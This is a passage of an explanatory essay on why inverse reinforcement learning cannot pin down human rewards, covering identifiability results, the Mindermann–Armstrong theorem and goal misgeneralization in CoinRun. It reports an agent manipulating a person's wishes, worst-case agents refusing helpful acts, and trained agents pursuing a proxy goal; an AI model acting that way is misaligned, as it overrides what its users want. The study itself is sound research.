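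This removes the robot's doubt without any evidence. The owner presumably cares about what she hears, not about pressing the button, and a robot that has learned to value pressing the button will keep doing so for an owner who hates music. A neural network might reach the same reward through its inductive bias, if one score for an action is easier to learn than a separate score for each outcome. Skalse and colleagues similarly remark that if the states an agent can reach in its new environment are very different from those in training, what it has learned about reward in the new states will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

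A designer can restore the outcomes by treating "music is on" and "talk is on" as states with their own rewards, but this also brings back the doubt about what those rewards are. Cao and colleagues prove that for a demonstrator who balances reward against varied behaviour, any assignment of long-run values to states is compatible with her choices in a single environment. An evening of music could therefore be worth 10 or −8, as before, if the value of talk is adjusted to compensate.

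They also count how many unknowns the data leave undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values, one for each state and action. The demonstrator's choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers. With ten states and four actions, the learner has 30 numbers for 40 unknowns, which leaves one free number per state however long it watches.

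### Recordings that show how things turned out

Demonstrations don't settle the radio question because the owner chooses before she knows what will come on. The robot can instead play her recordings of an evening of music and an evening of talk, then ask which she prefers. If her choices are as noisy as in the earlier examples, she picks the music about 12 per cent of the time under the mild reward, almost always under the music reward and almost never under the talk reward. A few answers will rule out at least one of the three rewards.

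In the limit, such answers fix the score of every single outcome. Skalse and colleagues show this by comparing a clip of one step with an empty clip, which scores 0. If P is the probability that the owner prefers the one-step clip and β measures how consistently she chooses, the reward for that step is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P))

So the designer can resolve this ambiguity without changing the environment, by collecting a different kind of data. As before, the learner has to know how noisy her choices are, and no clip can show an outcome that is impossible under the training dynamics.

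### Watching the same person under other odds

A learner that has only demonstrations has to watch them in another environment to narrow down the reward. The three rewards for the radio recommend different behaviour at other stations, so they are a case of what *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls experimental ambiguity. In that paper, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh prove that a learner free to choose the dynamics can discover everything about a reward except its units.

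Their method begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The learner pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the demonstrator can stay where she is or move to the other state of the pair. Each round halves the candidates, and a second tournament finds the worst state. Then, in every remaining state, the demonstrator can stay for certain or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The learner adjusts the odds until she is nearly indifferent between the two options, and those odds give the value of the state. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), for d states and a precision of ε. About 21 environments are enough for a hundred states and a precision of one hundredth of the range.

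An owner with the talk reward stops switching the radio on when music passes 53 per cent, one with the mild reward stops at 75 per cent, and one with the music reward never stops. The robot can therefore tell all three apart in two more evenings, if it sees the owner choose optimally at a station with 60 per cent music and at another with 90 per cent.

Few designers can freely set the odds of where each action leads, so Amin and Singh also simulated a learner that could only add walls to a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest 0, and the learner had to infer these values from the demonstrator's routes. After a single maze, the largest error for any square was above 5 points, even with the best of the many mazes and settings they tried. When the learner chose each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27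 after 25 mazes. With random mazes it was 0.97 and seemed to have stopped falling. Adding new environments also stops helping if they all resemble each other.

### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for two environments to settle the reward up to a constant. Let w and w̃ be any two functions that assign a number to each state. The environments are *value-distinguishing* if the equation

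w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is the same in all states. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. The left side is a change to the reward that would go unnoticed in the first environment, and the right side is one that would go unnoticed in the second. The condition says that any change that escapes both is a constant added everywhere.

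*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a designer can run before collecting any data. The designer puts both sets of dynamics into one matrix, with a row for each state and action and a column for each state in each environment. For n states, the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. In a grid of 100 squares, two experts were enough when a random step replaced the chosen move 40 per cent of the time for one and 20 per cent for the other. The rank condition also held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states.

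Two experts with different discount rates can sometimes pass the test in a single environment, but they would not help with the radio. As long as the odds are even, a patient owner and an impatient one both see an average of 1, so neither reveals how that average divides.

Passing the test does not guarantee a good estimate either. Cao and colleagues warn that the estimate can be unstable if the environments are too similar. If a station plays 51 per cent music, an error of 0.01 in the estimated value of switching on the radio becomes an error of 0.5 in the score for music. At 90 per cent, the same error becomes about 0.01.

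In both papers, rewards depend on states and actions. Cao and colleagues note that letting the reward also depend on the successor state adds nothing in a fixed environment, since the learner can use the average reward over successor states. But that average changes between environments. An owner with the mild reward gets 1 point on average from switching on the radio at one station and 0.2 at another, so a learner looking for a single score for the action will find none that fits both. The designer can learn from this failure that outcomes matter and that the model needs states for them.

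### What no number of experts reveals

Some of the ambiguity remains no matter how many experts provide data. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, one that changes over time without any influence from the agent or the rest of the environment, such as the weather. If the owner enjoys rain, every plan she could make earns the same extra reward from it, so nobody can infer from her behavior that she enjoys it.

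Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the experts so far also yields an optimal policy in a new environment. If so, the robot can act optimally there without knowing which of those rewards is correct. The test succeeds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. They tried it on a 400-state grid in which wind from one of four directions pushed the agent. The reward never became identifiable, but after four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, a fifth added no information, and the learned reward gave optimal behaviour under other winds as well.

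They found the same in a model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity. Two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, yet the reward recovered from them was good enough for a third environment with far larger shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and investment, two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

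This doubt never goes away, but it doesn't make the agent cautious unless the agent gains influence over the variable. A robot that could control when it rains on the garden would need to know whether the owner likes rain, and it couldn't learn that from earlier demonstrations.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so two papers from 2026 study which environments to use. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who already knows the reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. They prove that even unlimited demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops can leave the reward ambiguous if they all come from a single environment. For example, if all the routes through a maze cross the same number of grey squares, no feedback about those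 routes can reveal what a grey square is worth.

Their teacher lists everything that the training environments could reveal about the reward. It repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most to what the environments already chosen reveal, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. They tested this on small grids and on mazes with lava, with 50 layouts of each, and set 10 aside to measure how well the learned reward transferred. Over ten repetitions, the loss in the unseen layouts was zero in the grids and close to zero in the lava mazes for every kind of feedback. Losses were clearly larger with a teacher that spread the same number of queries at random.

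The random teacher used at least as many environments as the careful teacher. With demonstrations in the lava mazes, it used 7.1 on average and the careful teacher used 5.5, so the choice of environments and queries mattered more than their number. The tests show that varied layouts help, but because every action had a deterministic outcome, they don't show how well the method would handle changes in the probabilities of outcomes.

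A robot that doesn't know the reward can't plan its lessons in this way. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed list of dynamics and ask an expert for demonstrations under the ones it chooses. It starts by taking each in turn, because it knows too little to tell which would be useful. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it picks the dynamics with the largest *information gain*, which is high when demonstrations would reveal a lot about parts of the reward for which the learner has little evidence.

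Villin and colleagues prove that information gain also limits how badly the learned reward can do. After the opening phase, the loss under any dynamics on the list is at most the information gain there times a factor that is the same for the whole list. The learner therefore goes to the dynamics where its reward might transfer worst. After n rounds, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and this rate does not depend on the length of the list. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

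These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. For dynamics not on the list, some error may also remain no matter how many rounds are run. It comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics can reveal. The information gain for those parts is zero, so the learner never looks for them.

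### How long the caution lasts

The worst-case robot left the radio off at 90 per cent music because switching it on was worth less than silence under two of its three rewards. Suppose it now watches the owner at the stations with 60 and 90 per cent music.

| She switches it on at 60% | At 90% | Reward that remains | Both agents at 90% music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Music | Switch it on |
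| Yes | No | Mild | Leave it off |
| No | No | Talk | Leave it off |

In two of the three cases the radio stays silent because the robot now knows that silence is better, not because it is being cautious. The expected-reward and worst-case agents act the same way, and neither has a reason to ask. Varied data therefore end this kind of caution, whatever the result. This can happen well before the data identify the reward, as in the windy grid, where the same behaviour was optimal under every remaining reward.

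The owner may provide such data without anyone planning it. Rolland and colleagues point out that one expert who adapts to a changing environment is as good as several experts in different ones. If she still works the radio herself when the schedule changes, the robot can learn what she wants from her first evenings under the new one, and needs to be cautious only until it has. But if the robot has taken over the radio by then, she no longer demonstrates anything, so it has to ask or wait for her to complain. If it can do neither, the expected-reward robot will play her something she may hate.

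If a station begins to broadcast football, the robot cannot tell from any mixture of music and talk whether the owner likes it. Football is as new to it as lava was to Alice's robot, and a robot that plans for the worst case may leave the radio off again until it finds out.

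## A person whose rationality is unknown

In every case so far, the robot knew how its owner's wishes lead to her actions. It assumed that she plans perfectly or makes mistakes at a known rate, so it could learn more about her reward from a new radio schedule or a well-chosen question. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a learner that must infer both the reward and the person's way of planning from her behaviour. They proved that her behaviour then cannot rule out any reward.

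### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

A *planner*, in their terms, is a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. It includes all of a person's skill, habits and biases. The robot sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if

p(R) = π

Suppose the owner leaves the dirty pans in the sink every night and scrubs them in the morning, when the food has dried on. She may prefer a quiet evening, or she may want clean pans but put the job off and be annoyed with herself at breakfast. Let the *wash reward* W give 1 point for washing the pans in the evening and 0 for leaving them. Its negative, −W, gives −1 for washing them and 0 for leaving them.

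| How she plans | Rewards under which she leaves the pans |
|---|---|
| Always does what scores highest | −W |
| Always does what scores lowest | W |
| Puts off tedious jobs, wanted or not | W and −W |
| Leaves the pans whatever her reward is | Every reward |

The general result follows from the last planner in the table. For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward, so every reward belongs to some compatible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong call the proof trivial and compare the result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

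In Bayesian terms, the robot needs the probability of the behaviour under each reward, which is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so it has no value until somebody supplies the prior P(p). The behaviour cannot supply it.

### The same behaviour in every environment

A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R behave the same way. If a policy π has expected total reward J(π) under R, it has −J(π) under −R, so the policy with the highest total under R has the lowest under −R. This holds for any dynamics and discount rate. Watching the owner at several radio stations therefore doesn't help tell the two apart, and neither does asking her to compare recordings, because a minimiser would pick the one she likes less.

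Mistakes don't help identify the minimiser either. In the newspaper example, recycling an unwanted paper was worth 1 point, and an owner with c = 0.2 did it with probability 0.55. If c is −0.2 and recycling is worth −1, the product of c and the reward is still 0.2, so the probability is still 0.55.

Mindermann and Armstrong add this ambiguity to the representational and experimental ambiguities that Amin and Singh described. Unlike experimental ambiguity, it can remain even when the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it is the clearest case of the strong reading of "no amount of data".

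In an online post about the result, Armstrong argues that even a complete description of someone's brain would not settle what that person wants. He imagines a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a second button. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, as forced brain surgery would. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. All three accounts fit the agent's program, even though the whole program is known.

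Steinhardt and Evans give a more familiar case in a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and in denial. The theory that he values it predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of imagined situations, so even unlimited data from such situations would not lead a standard algorithm to his true values.

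### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong tested whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out a sensible reward. They measured the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A few extra lines of code can reproduce the owner's behaviour from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the behaviour.

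| Planner | Reward | What a robot that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what she does | Always 0 | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Copy her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | Anything except what she would do |

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify how large each of her biases is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a reasonable pair would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and even one person's judgements change with the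 order of the questions.

This part of the argument is weaker, and Mindermann and Armstrong state its conclusion as a conjecture. If her behaviour really comes from a reward and a biased planner, a reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in an earlier version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, that the reasonable pair is more complex if the pattern of her mistakes remains complex even for someone who knows her behaviour. They acknowledge that a simple way of calculating the mistakes from the behaviour would undermine this assumption.

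The problem with R and −R does not depend on the conjecture. A program can turn a reasonable pair into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner undo the change. This adds a few symbols at most, however complicated the person is. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a ten-bit difference would still mean odds of about a thousand to one. But which of the two rewards is more probable depends on the programming language, which has nothing to do with what she wants.

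Rohin Shah wrote in an introduction to Armstrong's post that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought the result suggested, but did not prove, that the complexity penalties used in machine learning would fail in the same way.

### Copying the owner and helping her

A robot that only has to copy the owner doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity. Every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour, so the robot can leave the pans in the sink as she does without knowing why.

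Shah's earlier point that certainty about the policy is enough doesn't extend to helping her, because the theorem behind it assumes a known planner. When the planner is unknown, the robot can learn from the data what she does, but not what would be best for her. A helpful robot would wash her pans in the evening if she wants them clean, but leave them alone if she wants quiet. These two rewards call for different actions even in the kitchen where the robot trained, so the doubt matters without any distribution shift.

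Christiano calls a version of this the easy goal inference problem, because the learner has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Even then, Christiano explains, the hard part for the learner is to find a better policy than the human one it learns from. To do better than people, the learner has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

### When R and −R both remain possible

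Suppose the robot has narrowed the owner's reward to R, with probability w, or −R, with probability 1 − w. An expected-reward agent then scores each policy by

w · J(π) + (1 − w) · (−J(π)) = (2w − 1) · J(π)

This is the score under R multiplied by a constant. If w is above one half, the constant is positive, so the agent chooses the same policy as if it were certain of R. The following results are for the pans, with W in place of R.

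| Probability of W | Average score for washing | Expected-reward agent | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Washes | Washes |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Washes | Leaves them |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | Washes | Leaves them |
| 0.5 | 0 | Indifferent | Leaves them |
| 0.49 | −0.02 | Leaves them | Leaves them |

When w is 51 per cent, the expected-reward agent acts without hesitation, even though it is almost as uncertain as it could be. At 49 per cent it does the opposite just as readily. At exactly 50 per cent it is indifferent between all its options, including those that R counts as disastrous. Her behaviour cannot change w, so the prior alone determines which case applies. The smaller constant matters only if acting has a known downside that R leaves out. If electricity for the hot water costs 0.05, the agent stops washing pans once w falls below 52.5 per cent, because the expected benefit is too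 small, not because washing might be harmful.

The worst-case agent looks more careful, but it also refuses every helpful act. For any policy, the lower of J(π) and −J(π) is at most zero, so the agent can do no better than a policy that scores zero under both rewards. In this kitchen, it leaves the pans even if W is 99.9 per cent likely. It would also refuse to carry someone out of a burning kitchen if R rewarded that, because anything good under R is equally bad under −R.

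Doing nothing isn't always neutral. If R also subtracted a point for pans left overnight, −R would add one, and leaving them would be as risky as washing them. The agent could then only hedge, for instance by washing the pans on a random half of the evenings.

Measuring the worst case by regret leads to the same kind of hedge. If M is the highest total any policy can reach under R, and m the lowest, then a policy with total J falls short of the best by M − J under R and by J − m under −R. These two shortfalls add up to M − m, so at least one is half of that or more. In the original pans example, M is 1 and m is 0, and washing on half the evenings limits the expected shortfall to half a point per evening. Armstrong and Mindermann use this argument to show that no policy has worst-case regret below half the largest possible regret, a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved in a related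 setting.

An expected-reward agent in this position isn't cautious at all. A worst-case agent is cautious by the definition used so far, since it gives up reward as currently estimated, but its caution is of little use because it doesn't single out dangerous actions. No action is acceptable under both rewards, because one always loses what the other gains. If the rewards were not exact opposites, the robot might find an action acceptable under both. For example, an owner who wants clean pans and one who wants a quiet evening might both be glad if it filled the pans with water.

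Doubt about the planner can even make an expected-reward agent less cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change what a person wants and assigns a small probability to her new wishes being as genuine as her old ones. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 1 point, and talking her into easily satisfied wishes is worth 30 points if the new wishes are as genuine and 0.5 if they aren't. If the agent assigns a probability of only 2 per cent to their being as genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 1.09 points, so the agent manipulates her.

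### Assumptions about how people plan

Researchers can restrict the planner by assumption. If they assume, as before, that the person is noisily optimal, only shaping remains undetermined in a fixed environment, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers can sometimes treat the reward as known instead, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, which makes it easier to work out what the player believes. Economists and machine learning researchers choose different assumptions because they have different goals, but both fields need some assumptions.

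How much a learner can infer about a person's preferences depends on what it assumes about her rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to act well. If the learner assumes only that her average shortfall approaches zero over time, it can in general infer only her preferred action in each state. If it assumes that her mistakes follow the standard noisy model, it can bound the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often she visits each state. But she would need to know the exact value of every action to follow that model perfectly, and people with limited time and knowledge don't make mistakes that way.

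Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot provide. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. In their example, a contestant misspells a word at a spelling bee, calls himself an idiot, and blushes. If the learner assumes that shame and regret are evidence of a missed goal, it can infer that he wanted to spell the word correctly. Without that assumption, his words and his blush are only more behaviour to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that the learner should not end up trying to minimise shame.

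In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a reader objected that obvious assumptions already rule out the absurd rewards. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he thought a reward that ranks stabbing higher could surely be dropped. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward is easy, but a huge number of others remain, and nobody had stated the assumptions in enough detail to make the method work. Another commenter questioned the assumption that people serve their own goals better than random actions would. If human activity is making the future worse than random actions would, a machine relying on this assumption would conclude that people want a bad future.

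If people usually do better than chance by their own standards, we can rule out exact opposites such as −R, which would require the owner to be a perfect minimiser of her own reward. But the robot still can't tell whether she is putting off the pans or enjoying her evening, since under either explanation she does well most of the time.

A robot can also look for evidence about particular mistakes. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks for extra demonstrations in which the person attends to features she may have neglected the first time. It assumes that her reward is the same in both sets of demonstrations, but that her rationality is high for the features it asked her to attend to and low for the rest. The new demonstrations can then correct the old ones, provided that her choices follow her wishes more closely when she pays attention. The designers assume this change in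 her rationality rather than inferring it from the data.

### Confident mistakes

Assumptions about how a person plans can remove doubt about what she wants, even when the assumptions are wrong. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. One learner assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on the last day, the learner's estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. Another learner allowed that she might give extra weight to immediate effort, and it never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

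Testing a learner's predictions may not reveal the error. In another of their examples, a person does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model based on the assumption that she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a model that has her goal right but a few details wrong may be less accurate. But the first model will wrongly predict that she keeps doing the boring work when a short cut to the goal appears.

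*Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. It also cites Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one, in a separate step from learning the reward, and met significant practical difficulties.

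A wrong assumption can also stop the kitchen robot from asking a useful question. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on W and −W, assumes that the owner is noisily rational with c = 1, and sees her leave the pans every evening. Each evening multiplies the odds against W by about 2.7, so after five evenings the robot gives W a probability of 0.7 per cent.

Now suppose the robot also allows a 20 per cent chance that she puts off tedious jobs and would leave the pans equally often under either reward. The probability of W then settles at about 17 per cent, and watching her for more evenings will not lower it. At a discount rate of 0.9, knowing that she wants the pans washed is worth 10 points over all the evenings to come. An honest answer from her is therefore worth about 1.7 points to this robot and 0.07 to the one that does not allow for procrastination. If interrupting her loses 0.2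 points, as before, only this robot asks her.

That robot is usefully cautious only because it assumes that she puts off washing up but not that she misreports what she wants. If it also thought she was as likely to say the opposite of what she wants as to tell the truth, her answer would give it no information, and it would leave the pans without asking.

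## A game-playing agent trained with the coin always in the same place

The robots in the earlier cases kept track of several candidate rewards, even when no data could show which was right, but most neural networks do not. Training adjusts a single network until it scores well, and if two goals would score equally well, the finished network pursues one and keeps no record of the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game.

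### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character reaches the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Their agent saw only the screen's pixels and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. Two rewards therefore fit every training level. The *coin reward* gives 10 points for reaching the coin, and the *end reward* gives 10 for reaching the end of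 the level. Like the clear-table reward and the newspapers-only reward, they differ only in situations that never came up in training.

For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. This happened consistently when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

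Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, whereas an agent whose skills fail gets stuck or wanders. To make the distinction exact, they compare two probabilities of a path τ through the environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over the goals an agent might be pursuing, and the second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over fixed rules that map each observation to a move. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that had lost its way.

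Langosco and colleagues show their failure rates in a chart, but a later replication gives exact figures. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

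When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test, and more random placement helped further. Variety helped less in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

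### Who is in doubt

Unlike the kitchen robot, which had to work out what its owner wanted, the CoinRun agent received a correct reward from the game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the CoinRun example to distinguish two kinds of failure. In *goal misspecification*, the designer writes the wrong objective, as Alice did when she forgot about lava. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent may learn a different goal that coincided with the objective in training, even when the objective is perfect.

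In CoinRun, the ambiguity is in what the policy has learned to pursue, not in a learned reward. Langosco and colleagues relate it to the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described. Someone who watched the agent only on the training levels could not tell whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, so a Bayesian observer would keep both possibilities open. But this uncertainty is only the observer's, because the agent has no probabilities for the two rewards and nothing in its training would have given it a reason to calculate them.

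One part of the agent, the *critic*, does resemble a learned reward. It predicts how much reward is still to come, and was trained together with the *actor*, which chooses moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions for 950 images were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction tended to peak just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

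The same training produced a critic that valued the wall and an actor that had learned to move right. A designer who inspected only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behavior. Even if the critic had valued the coin correctly, the actor might not have pursued it.

### Why the agent did not hesitate

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem in terms of two functions that a network could compute, both of which do well on the training data. Which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. Because training produces only one, the agent has no second function to compare it with when the coin moves.

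Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it uses simpler features than the intended goal or brings more frequent rewards. In CoinRun, a network can learn to keep moving right without learning to recognise a coin. Researchers call the tendency to learn simpler features *simplicity bias*. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a medical example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A network can learn to detect the drain and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

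It is hard to predict which feature a network will find simplest. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour when they used other mazes and objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

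Such an agent may not hesitate even when it has clear evidence of a mistake. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could see the penalties it received, and a learner that still considered "visit the spheres in the right order" a possible goal could have used those penalties to change course.

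A system can also appear cautious because of a misgeneralized habit, so a question or a defensive move is not good evidence that it is tracking its own uncertainty. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten arithmetic examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When then given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. In another experiment, an agent trained on short games kept collecting shields in longer ones after all the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result.

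### Training networks to disagree

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that do well in training, and handing over to a person when their outputs differ. They note that such a system can be as over-cautious as a robot that plans for the worst case, or as dependent on its prior as one that averages over the possibilities. The system also has to find these functions, and training several networks separately may not be enough, because each is biased towards simple solutions.

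Lee and colleagues addressed this with a method called DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs, or *heads*. The heads must agree on the labelled training data but give different predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. If all the cows in the training photos stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one head can learn to recognise the animals and another the background, so they disagree on a photo of a cow in the desert.

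The method adjusts the heads f₁, f₂, … to minimise

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ K(fᵢ)

L is a head's error on the labelled data. I is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the new data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. K discourages a head from giving the same answer to everything. The two numbers λ set the weight of each term.

Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information because rewarding disagreement would not work. The second head could then output "camel" whenever the first output "cow", even though both relied on the same background. If each answer comes up half the time, two heads share 1 bit of information whether they always agree or always disagree. They share none if their answers are independent, which is much easier to achieve by relying on different features.

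The test used photos of water birds and land birds, with every photo of a water bird on land or a land bird on water removed from the training data. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two networks or heads | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Better member of an ordinary ensemble | 36.0% |
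| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels from the new setting did little to help the ordinary ensemble because neither member had learned to recognise the birds well enough. One of the DivDis heads had learned to do so, and the labels were needed only to identify that head. In another test, a single label was enough to identify the right head.

This kind of doubt is meant to be temporary. The system requests labels for the images on which the heads disagree most, then keeps the best head and discards the others. It also needs unlabelled examples of the new situation before it can look for alternatives. A designer who suspects that coins may appear elsewhere can supply these examples, but Alice could not have supplied pictures of lava unless she had already thought of it.

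Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and their algorithm compared what the agent saw with the training levels. The algorithm produced two possible rewards, which matched the coin reward and the end reward. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one picture for each reward and chose the correct reward, and the agent then trained on it for 100,000 more steps.

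| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Trains on the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

The algorithm turned an ambiguity hidden in the policy into an explicit choice between two rewards, which a person could settle with one bit of information. That bit improved performance by about 6 percentage points. The result needs independent confirmation because the algorithm is proprietary and the company behind it ran the tests, which covered only one game.

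### An ensemble that asks for help

An agent can also use disagreement to decide how to act when nobody has settled the question. *Learning to Be Cautious* tests this with handwritten digits. The agent sees a digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25 points, and the researchers think of it as asking for help. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters, for which nobody has defined the reward.

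A single network that chose the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help with fewer than 2 per cent of the clothes. The researchers then trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. In each of 100 rounds, they took as many as 20 unused networks and adjusted the policy to do better under the k least favourable of them, following the k-of-N rule described earlier.

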